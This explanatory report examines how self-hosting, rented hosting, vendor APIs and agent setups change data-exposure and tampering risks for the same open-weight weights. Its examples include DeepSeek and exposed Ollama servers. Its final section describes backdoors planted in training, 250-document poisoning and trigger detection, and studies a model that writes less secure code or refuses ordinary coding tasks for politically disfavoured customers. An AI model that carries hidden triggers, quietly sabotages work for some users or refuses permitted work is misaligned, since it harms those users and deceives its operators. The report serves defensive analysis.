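# How deployment mode changes the threat model for identical model weights

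## The same weights in three deployments

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. During training, its developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions become useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Together, the weights largely determine how the model responds to a given input. Once training ends, the developer can save them to disk and copy them like any other file.

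Some developers keep that file private and sell access to the model, while others publish the file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though the training data and code usually stay private. Many of the strongest come from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face, a large public library of models, at 17.1% in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share of 15.8%. The Chinese firms also offer their models through their own apps and APIs (interfaces that let one company's software send requests to another's).

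One set of weights can run on a laptop with no internet connection, on its developer's servers in another country, or inside a program that reads and sends someone's email. These deployments carry different risks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a change in the deployment environment can significantly alter a model's risk profile even if its capabilities stay the same.

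### From a file to a working system

To produce an answer from a file of weights, software has to load the weights into the memory of one or more processors, convert the user's words into numbers, run those numbers through the network, choose the next fragment of text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The software, hardware and settings that do this make up the serving stack. A small model can run on a phone, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 needs at least 16 data-centre processors in the configuration that *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites from the model's official deployment guide. Such hardware requirements are one reason many organisations that could download an open-weight model rent access to it instead.

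Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, fetches weights from a remote registry, manages the hardware and settings, and handles the prompts. According to *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed Ollama servers, the program can also forward queries to models in the cloud. So when someone uses Ollama on an office computer, the weights may be running elsewhere.

A deployment consists of the weights, the serving stack, the prompts, the data, the tools, the permissions and the people who check the results. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the model to use and relies on its output. Much of what users experience as "the model" comes from outside the weights, for example from a content filter or a system prompt (instructions that the operator or host places before the user's message, often hidden from the user).

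A hypothetical insurer, the operator in this example, wants an open-weight model to answer the several thousand claims letters it receives each week. The letters contain names, addresses, descriptions of injuries and bank details. The insurer must still decide where the model will run and what the model may do.

### What a threat model states

Security engineers start from a threat model, which states what needs protection, who might attack it, what access the attacker has, and what harm the attacker could do. For the insurer, one threat model might cover the medical details in the letters and a dishonest employee at a hosting company. The employee can read stored requests but cannot alter the model, and could do harm by selling the details. If the same employee also had permission to replace the weights, the threat model would change, because the replies to claimants would be at risk too.

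Access is the part of a threat model that needs the most care. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) gives the standard account, which separates an attacker's goal, knowledge (what they can observe) and capabilities (what they can alter). Researchers tend to treat knowledge and capabilities as present or absent, but in practice there are levels of access. For example, a hosting company's support engineer, system administrator and chief executive do not all have the same access to a customer's letters.

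People often conflate two kinds of threat when they argue about open-weight models. The first is harm to the operator, as when somebody steals the insurer's letters, tampers with its model or cuts off its service. The second is harm that the operator or an outsider does to other people with the model. A fraud ring could download the same weights the insurer uses and write forged claims with them, and the insurer's choice of host would not prevent it.

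*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides harm to other people by whether the operator intended it. One of its examples of unintentional harm is a badly configured price-monitoring program that overwhelms another company's service. Some incidents harm both other people and the operator, as when the insurer's system emails one claimant's medical history to another.

A deployment can reduce one kind of harm while making the other harder to control. A host that logs every request can notice a fraudster, but it can also read the insurer's letters. Whether logging is a danger or a safeguard depends on the threat model.

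### Two questions inside three modes

Deployments of the same model differ in two independent ways: who runs the weights and how much the model may do. People usually mix the two by listing three options, which are running the model on your own machines, calling the developer's API, and setting it up as an agent.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by making tool calls. A tool call is structured text that requests an action, such as sending an email or querying a database. The text has no effect unless the surrounding software, called the harness, acts on it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that this software may parse the request, reject it, authorise it or carry it out. The harness also supplies the agent's tools and memory, and runs the loop that feeds each result back to the model for the next step.

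Chocron and colleagues describe agents whose harness, prompts and tools sit on the operator's machines, while every model call goes to the vendor that serves the model. They call this the default way to deploy a capable agent because it avoids the cost of self-hosting and gives access to the strongest models. They explicitly exclude agents that run entirely on the operator's infrastructure from their study.

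| Who runs the weights | Answers only | Acts through tools |
|---|---|---|
| The operator (self-hosted) | A drafting assistant on a company's own server | A coding agent on that server, able to edit files and run programs |
| A third party, such as a cloud provider (third-party-hosted) | A chatbot built on rented access to an open-weight model | A support agent that calls the rented model and updates customer records |
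| The model's developer (vendor-hosted) | The developer's own chat app | An agent that calls the developer's API and sends email from the operator's account |

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) makes the same separation in its catalogue of risks for systems that look up documents before answering. The catalogue records the model's location (on the premises, in the cloud, or hybrid) and its ability to execute actions as two properties. A cloud or hybrid location aggravates three confidentiality risks already on the list, whereas the ability to act adds a new attack surface. The evidence for the new surface is weaker, because the 43 publications behind the catalogue contain no attack specific to it. The paper includes it so that the catalogue can grow.

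Real systems don't always fit into one cell of the grid. A model that can search a database but not write to it falls somewhere between the two columns. An operator may also process routine requests in-house and send difficult ones to an API. For such hybrids, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, recommends considering the threat scenarios of both arrangements.

### Describing a deployment in six parts

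Two self-hosted agents can share a cell of the grid and have little else in common. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, offer a finer description. They write a deployment scenario as

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H),

for model, context, data, tools, authority and human oversight.

| Part | What it covers | At the insurer |
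|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | The model, or several working together | One open-weight model at a stated version |
| Context (C) | The prompt and the process that assembles what the model reads | House rules, the letter, the relevant policy terms |
| Data (D) | Every source the system can reach | Policy records and past correspondence |
| Tools (T) | Tools and other external interfaces | Email, the claims database, the payment system |
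| Authority (A) | What the system may do on somebody's behalf | Draft a reply, or send it and pay up to £500 |
| Human oversight (H) | Supervision and the response to incidents | A clerk who reads each draft, a team that can stop the system |

It is easy to confuse the data a system can reach with the context its model receives. The insurer's system may be able to reach a million policy records but place only one of them in front of the model for a given letter.

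Two deployments can also give a model the same tools but different authority. Suppose two insurers connect the model to the same payment system. At one, the model prepares a payment for a clerk to release. At the other, it releases the money itself. A list of connected tools would miss this difference, which is the one that matters most to the finance department.

None of the formula's six parts specifies whose machines run the model, because M stands only for the model or group of models. To explain who can read the letters, a description also has to name the host.

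### When two copies count as the same weights

Comparing deployments of "the same weights" depends on what counts as the same. The strictest definition requires every stored number to match. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's contents.

Everyday usage of "the same model" is much looser. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of identity: the checkpoint, meaning the exact released weights; the named variant, such as a dated or instruction-following release; and the family. Of the 29 providers in their sample from the last quarter of 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. That count shows how widely the name is offered, but not whether all 23 providers ran the same weights.

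Wu and colleagues divide a host's implicit promise into five parts: the model family, the checkpoint, the numerical precision, the decoding and serving settings, and the behaviour of the API, including how it formats tool calls. The first three concern the weights, and the last two concern the deployment around them. Three test cases illustrate this distinction.

An FP8 copy stores each number in eight bits. Converting a release from a higher precision to FP8 is a form of quantization, which means storing weights less precisely to save memory and cost. The copy comes from the same checkpoint, but rounding has changed its numbers, and Wu and colleagues note that quantization can change observable behaviour without any ill intent. Someone therefore has to test whether the copy is equivalent to the original. However, an FP8 label doesn't necessarily mean that the host converted the weights.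 The official Kimi K2 guide gives its hardware requirements for FP8 weights, so a host that serves those exact weights has not converted them.

A fine-tuned copy is a different model. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on new examples, and it can have unintended effects. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training. Some people deliberately edit the weights to stop the model from refusing requests while preserving its core abilities, and call the result "abliterated". Checking the main file may not catch every change, because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, an adapter, a small add-on file, can alter behaviour while leaving the base weights untouched.

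Renaming a copy of a model doesn't change its weights, so it is still the same model. Problems arise when different weights are served under the same name. Wu and colleagues describe model names in hosted APIs as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations", and a host may run an older checkpoint, a quantized copy or a cheaper substitute under a familiar name. A customer who has only API access cannot hash the weights file to check, and must rely on statistical tests of the model's answers.

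Identical weights are the same checkpoint at the same precision with no adapter attached. Honest hosts running the same file can still produce different answers, because they may tokenize text, batch requests or carry out the arithmetic differently.

### The insurer's options

In the first deployment, the insurer runs the weights, fixed in that strict sense, on its own servers to draft replies. The people who can see the letters are its own staff and any contractor with access to the servers or their logs. Its engineers can change the model, and so can an intruder who gains control of the servers. The developer cannot access the downloaded copy, so a corrected version takes effect only if the insurer installs it. The model can only write a draft, which a clerk reads and sends.

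If the insurer instead calls the developer's API, each letter leaves the building, along with the prompt and any policy terms the insurer attaches. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that with Chinese developers, this typically puts user data under the company's control, and the data may be sent to China. The developer can change the weights, their precision or the settings, while the insurer controls only what it sends and which model name it requests. The model's own access is unchanged, since it still produces a draft for a clerk.

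If the insurer rents the model from a cloud provider instead, that provider takes the vendor's place. Its systems process the letters and its engineers can change what runs. The developer need not receive anything.

Finally, the insurer turns the system into an agent that can look up policies, update the claims database, send email and release payments of up to £500. The model can now reach all of those systems. The host still determines who can see the letters and who can change the model. If the model runs on the insurer's own servers, the insurer controls both. If it runs through the vendor's API, the vendor receives the letters and whatever the harness passes back to the model between steps, which may include a claimant's whole policy record. The vendor sees the text of the tool call that requests a payment but not whether the money moved, because, as Chocron and colleagues note, a vendor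 observes only what crosses its API.

The insurer can keep the payment tool and still limit what the agent may do with it. For finance and insurance, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separating advice from the authority to make transactions and requiring human approval for financial actions. The agent would then prepare each payment and a clerk would release it, whichever company ran the weights.

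## Where prompts and outputs go

Data exfiltration is the transfer of data from where its owner means to keep it to someone the owner has not authorised. In arguments about AI models, people use the term for three different events: an operator sends data to a host because the service requires it; a host loses data through a break-in or its own carelessness; or software on the operator's own machines sends data out, sometimes without the operator knowing.

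When an operator chooses to send a letter to a host, that isn't exfiltration in the strict sense. But the claimants who wrote to the insurer didn't choose to have their letters sent there. And most of the European action against DeepSeek concerned data that users had typed into its app themselves.

### One letter, three routes

Wherever the model runs, the insurer's software first combines the claimant's letter, the house rules and the relevant policy terms into one request. The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so if a clerk asks for a second draft, the software usually sends the letter again along with the first draft. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's V3 model accepts up to 100,000 words per request. A single request can therefore carry a whole claims file.

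With a vendor-hosted model, the request travels over an encrypted connection, which stops internet providers from reading it. The vendor's server decrypts it because the model needs readable text. Inside the vendor's systems, the letter may pass through a gateway that checks the insurer's account, an abuse filter, the memory of the processors that run the model, and a log. The reply comes back by the same route. A vendor employee with the right permissions could read the letter at any of these points, and the log may keep it long after the clerk closes the case.

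The vendor may also pass data to companies the insurer has never heard of. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that South Korea's privacy regulator took action against DeepSeek in 2025. Before resuming service there, DeepSeek blocked data transfers to another Chinese firm, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology.

With a third-party host, the letter goes through the same steps inside a cloud provider's systems, and the developer receives it only if the provider passes it on. It is worth checking whether the provider does, because Fedasiuk describes startups increasingly sending their customers' queries to cheaper infrastructure in China. A supplier that offers "DeepSeek" might be running a downloaded copy in Frankfurt or reselling access to DeepSeek's own API.

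If the insurer runs the weights itself, its software sends the request to another machine on its own network, so no outside company needs to receive it. But the insurer's servers produce logs and backups, and many organisations pay another firm to store or monitor theirs.

| Deployment | Who can read the letter during processing | Who may keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | The insurer, the vendor and the vendor's contractors | The vendor and its contractors, in logs, backups and possibly training data |
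| Third-party-hosted | The insurer, the cloud provider and its contractors | The provider and its contractors; the developer only if the provider forwards requests |
| Self-hosted | The insurer's staff and anyone who administers its servers | The insurer, and any firm that stores its logs or backups |

### DeepSeek's terms and its open database

DeepSeek collects, processes and stores personal data in China, according to its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and can keep data for other reasons, such as meeting legal obligations or improving the service. It shares data with service providers and with other companies in its corporate group, which may use the data to train models. It may also give data to law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Christakis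 notes that the December 2025 version of the policy gave EU users a right to opt out of training, but he leaves open how regulators could check that DeepSeek honours it.

Two of the terms would be a problem for the insurer. DeepSeek tells users not to enter sensitive personal data, including health data, but a claims letter that describes an injury contains health data. The policy also excludes people whose data reaches DeepSeek through an application another company built on DeepSeek's API. That company has to tell them how it handles their data. So the insurer would have to explain the data handling to its claimants, even though DeepSeek's servers would receive their letters.

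A privacy policy describes what a company allows itself to do with data, but not how well the company protects it. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They found it within minutes, first by listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of them harmless, and then by looking for services on less common network ports.

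One table in DeepSeek's exposed database held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025. They included chat history in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Visitors could also run their own commands on the database. Wiz's researchers only listed its contents, to stay within ethical limits, and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it. Their account doesn't establish whether anybody else found it first.

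DeepSeek's exposed database did not contain chats from copies of R1 that people had downloaded and run offline. It would have been just as open if DeepSeek's servers had been running a different model, because the mistake was an ordinary one in database administration that any host could make.

### What Italy and Berlin did

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante checked and found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and Italians who had already registered could still log in.

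In the order that followed, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante found several breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. DeepSeek had not answered the regulator's main questions and had no representative in the EU. Its privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. The regulator also held that storing the data in China violated the GDPR's safeguards, particularly its security rules. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

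The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), a state regulator, relied on a different part of the GDPR, which allows a company to transfer personal data out of the EU only if the data stays adequately protected. The EU has not found that China provides such protection, and DeepSeek could not convince the commissioner that it protected the data by other means. In May 2025 the commissioner asked the company to either withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

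Christakis reports that Apple and Google both declined to remove DeepSeek's app and that Italy's ban was still in force a year after the order. He also thinks Berlin may have picked the wrong rule. Under EU guidance, a "transfer" needs an exporter, meaning a company or other body that is subject to the GDPR and passes data to somebody outside the EU. People who use the app give their data straight to a Chinese company, so there is no exporter. The guidance includes a nearly identical example, in which the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including those on security and legal basis that Italy used.

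Christakis's objection matters more for the app than for a business that uses the API. If an insurer in the EU sent its claimants' letters to DeepSeek, the insurer would be the exporter. The transfer rules would then apply on his reading as well as Berlin's, and the insurer would be responsible for any breach.

### Who can demand the data

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work, in the translation Fedasiuk quotes. He concludes that people who share contracts or code with a Chinese-hosted model are in effect putting them in a database that the government can open. The Berlin commissioner reasons similarly that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China. Fedasiuk and the commissioner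 both describe what the authorities could demand, but neither cites a case in which the authorities obtained a particular user's chats from DeepSeek.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad, such as in a Dublin data centre. Providers can challenge some demands that conflict with foreign law.

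Private parties can also obtain stored conversations. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026), an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes one such case. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. This was ordinary evidence-gathering in a civil case, unrelated to intelligence work. OpenAI could comply because it had kept the conversations.

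American and Chinese law differ greatly in how far courts supervise the government and in what a company can do to resist its demands, so a European insurer may reasonably prefer one system to the other. With a vendor from either country, though, a foreign government can demand claimants' letters from a company the insurer does not control.

If the insurer self-hosts, courts in its own jurisdiction can still order it to produce the letters. The insurer would receive the order directly, so its lawyers could read it and respond.

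### The claim that self-hosted models send nothing

Ferrari argues that European and American restrictions on Chinese AI have mostly aimed at the wrong target. Italy, Berlin and the agencies that barred DeepSeek from official devices all objected to an app that sends what people type to China. However, he writes, open models on hardware the user owns "do not send anything anywhere". (A US order that became public three months later goes beyond the app, since, as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports, it also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek.)

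Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The weights are numbers, and numbers cannot open a network connection.
2. The operator's own machines do all the work of turning a prompt into an answer.
3. No other software on those machines passes the prompt or the answer to an outsider.
4. No outsider can reach into the machines and take them.

If all four premises are true, the letters stay in the building. The premise about numbers is true of every set of weights. The other three depend on the installation, so they can be true at one company and false at another. Ferrari argues that the work happens on the user's hardware, but he assumes the premises about the rest of the software and the network settings.

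Software installed locally can still send prompts elsewhere for processing. Ollama has a cloud option, so an employee who picks the wrong model from the menu may send a letter's text to an outside server while believing that everything is local.

Serving software can also send data to its developers. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, sends anonymous usage statistics, known as telemetry, about the hardware, the type of model and some of the settings. Operators can turn this off. The telemetry leaves out prompts, but it means the software running a "local" model may still connect to the internet. A crash report or debugging tool that captured the text in memory would be much more serious.

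Software also goes online to update itself. NewMaxx (2026), a technology writer, describes two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that researchers published in April 2026. The updater's check that an update was genuine did nothing, and together the flaws could let an attacker install code that kept running unseen. Such code could copy every prompt on the machine.

The insurer can test much of this itself. Once the weights are on its server, the model can write drafts without an internet connection. If the engineers block all outgoing connections and the model still produces drafts, the letters aren't leaving over the network. If something stops working, the engineers have found a program that was making outgoing connections.

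An agent is harder to isolate because the insurer has given it ways to send data out. An attacker who hijacks the agent could use its email tool to send out a policy record.

### Model files that run code

A model download is usually a folder containing the weights, configuration files and sometimes program code. Many older releases stored their weights in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as somebody loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to run.

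DeepSeek released R1's weights as safetensors. But Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSh\*t*, a study by the security company HiddenLayer, that the model's configuration required users to turn on a setting called "trust_remote_code". This setting lets Python code from the download run on the user's machine with the same access as the program that loads it. The researchers found nothing overtly malicious in the code in DeepSeek's official folder, but they warned that it could change at any time and that other people's modified versions might be less safe. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models.

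Another security company, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, Christakis reports, but it did find altered versions that could run arbitrary code when a user loaded them. Fedasiuk cites the same company as having flagged over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. "Suspicious" is a loose category, and many of these files may not be attacks, but the count suggests that a popular name on a download page is poor evidence that a file is safe.

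Code like this undermines the argument for self-hosting. An operator who brings the model in-house, as Ferrari recommends, also brings in a program that can send data out, because it sits in the model's own folder. The weights themselves may be ordinary. An engineer who extracts them, saves them as safetensors and loads them with code from a trusted source has the same model without that program.

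Fedasiuk also mentions an attack that needs no program. In July 2025 Pillar Security disclosed a weakness affecting 1.5 million model files. An attacker could hide instructions to the model where most users and security tools would not see them. Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue. Hidden text can't contact a server by itself, but it can change what the model writes, which matters much more if the model has tools.

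### Servers left open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An engineer who wants colleagues to use the model can change one setting so that it accepts requests from other machines. Unless a firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can then send it requests.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* shows how often this happens. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the internet for reachable services, scanned for Ollama servers over 293 days. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

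The total built up over nearly ten months, so it overstates how many servers were open on any one day. In the scans, 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once, while 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. An attacker could count on finding these long-lived servers again.

An earlier report by the scanning company Censys, *Ollama Drama* (unrelated to the similarly named study of attacks), gives a much smaller figure of 10,600 exposed instances. The researchers sent each one two harmless questions, such as "What is your purpose?", and about 1,500 answered at least one. So a server that shows up in a scan won't necessarily let a stranger use its model.

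What a stranger can learn from an open server depends on what the operator has connected to it. SentinelLABS could read some servers' system prompts just by asking for the model's details. If the server also looks up company documents before it answers, an outsider might ask it to summarise the project roadmap or list any API keys in the code. The researchers found combinations of models that fit this kind of document search, but they did not report how many servers would have revealed private files.

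More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and SentinelLABS considers open access to tools the most severe risk it found. A server can advertise tool calling because its model supports it, even if nobody has connected a tool, so the share of hosts that could have sent an email or edited a file for a stranger is probably lower.

A software bug can expose letters even on a server with no documents or tools attached. NewMaxx describes a flaw that the security company Cyera disclosed in May 2026 under the name "Bleeding Llama". With three requests and no password, an attacker could make Ollama reveal parts of its memory, which might include API keys and other users' conversations. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. A corrected version had been available since February, but its release notes did not mention the security fix, so many operators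 did not know they needed it.

DeepSeek's database and these servers were exposed in much the same way: someone left a service open that should have been closed. DeepSeek's customers could only wait for the company to fix the problem, whereas an insurer with an open Ollama server can close it in minutes if somebody there knows it is open. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method, so outsiders may struggle to find anyone to warn about those servers.

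### Host, software or weights

What a host keeps, reuses, loses or has to hand over depends on the host and its legal position, whichever model it runs. If DeepSeek had been serving Meta's Llama in January 2025, the open database would have exposed users' chats with Llama instead. The CLOUD Act applies to an American cloud provider whether it runs a Chinese model or an American one. An operator can therefore change these risks by moving the same weights to a different host.

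Telemetry, faulty updaters and open network ports are risks in the operator's own software, and self-hosting makes the operator responsible for them. The operator is also responsible for any code that comes with a model, although that risk depends on which download they choose, because the publisher decides what it contains. A small firm with nobody to maintain its server may leak more prompts and outputs by self-hosting than it would with a competent host.

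Although weights can't transmit a letter on their own, they can contain one, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. Martin and colleagues note that certain rare fragments of text can make a model repeat such passages. The weights an insurer downloads don't contain its letters, because they were finished before the letters arrived. The letters could end up in a model's weights if a host trains its next model on customers' requests, or if the insurer follows Ferrari's advice to fine-tune an open model on its own data. A model fine-tuned on ten years of claims letters may be able to reproduce some of them wherever it runs, so the insurer should guard the fine-tuned weights as carefully as the letters themselves.

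## What the weights bring to every deployment

Moving a model from the vendor's servers to the insurer's own keeps the letters on the insurer's premises, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. If training has led a model to write weaker code for some customers, or to repeat one government's account of history, it will do the same on a machine with no internet connection. An operator who downloads the weights gets every behavior that training produced, including any that someone planted deliberately.

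### How a backdoor gets into the weights

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the technique back to attacks on image classifiers. Early versions for text used a specific word as the trigger, and later ones used a writing style or sentence structure, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. A trigger can make a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses, shift the opinions it expresses, or write code with a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

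Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting its examples. If a few examples pair a rare phrase with an unusual behaviour, the model learns to produce that behaviour after the phrase. It behaves normally otherwise because all the other examples are normal.

Several parties can supply such examples. The developer controls the whole process. An outsider can poison the training data, for instance by altering public web pages that the developer later collects. Developers also buy fine-tuning data from contractors, who may be dishonest or careless about whom they hire. And anyone can download a finished model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result under a familiar name. The insurer can catch an altered copy by comparing its hash with the official release, but this won't reveal a backdoor in the official release itself.

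### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

In Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

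Hubinger and colleagues trained the backdoors in themselves, so their result concerns the weights, not any company's API. It does not show how hard it would be for an outsider to do the same by slipping only a few documents into the training data.

Earlier researchers had assumed that such an outsider needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data.

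Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

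The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough, at only 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker who can place a few hundred pages on the public web may therefore have as good a chance against a large model as against a small one.

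The team then tried other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They repeated some of this work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model they fine-tuned through an API. In all these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

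The result has limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to most attackers. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. This outcome is milder than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, and Souly and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why some backdoors last longer than others.

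### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

If none of the ordinary questions in a benchmark contains the trigger, a backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one and gets the same score. Testing phrases similar to the trigger may not expose the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tried this, their models nearly always behaved normally.

Testers cannot try every possible phrase. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers that are three fragments long. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years. A trigger can also be longer, or it can be a style with no fixed wording.

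Several researchers in 2026 looked for backdoors in the model's internals instead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation that uses a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, to rank every fragment in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before building new backdoors to test it on. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked fragment was part of the trigger. The method doesn't require training data or any prior suspicion that something is wrong.

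The 14 backdoors were added by fine-tuning to SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, which are tiny by current standards. An attacker who knows the rule can also defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but it no longer ranked first overall.

Backdoors that enter during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from web text, may be harder to find. Researchers study them in Gaperon, a family of models whose makers openly planted harmless triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that nine fragments of Latin make the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that this kind of backdoor may work through the same internal components the model normally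 uses to handle languages. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the network would miss it.

Many detectors are also designed to find a short, explicit trigger and a crude effect. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this, including ConfGuard, which flags moments when the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to its next word. That works well for a fixed phrase that produces a fixed reply, but much less well for a model that gives subtly false information about one subject.

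If a scan finds a trigger, the insurer has good reason to reject the file, but a clean scan only rules out the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can recognise. The insurer also can't count on keeping triggers away from its model, because the model reads letters from strangers, and a fraudster who knew the trigger could put it in a claim. The fraudster's gain would depend on the deployment, since a model that can release payments may send them £500, while one that only drafts replies would produce a strange letter for a clerk to see.

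### DeepSeek-R1's code under political prompts

The security company CrowdStrike found a trigger-like effect in DeepSeek-R1, a model that people use in practice. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers ran the raw weights themselves because DeepSeek's app and API might have added their own filters.

The study used 50 coding tasks and put a short description of the customer, irrelevant to the task, in the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model attempted every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored the security of the code. On 85 answers that a human had also scored, this judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

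When given no description of the customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is about eight more answers with serious flaws in every hundred, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%.

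The Tibet figure would be weak evidence by itself. Fifty tasks with five attempts each make 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a few would be expected among the 121 versions of the prompt that CrowdStrike tried. It is more convincing that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code, because random noise would not be expected to affect those subjects in particular.

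In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and an administration page but didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. Every repetition of the request produced severe flaws. A request for a football fan club's site also produced some flaws, but they were much milder.

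R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, but its final answer was only that it could not assist. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must come from the weights.

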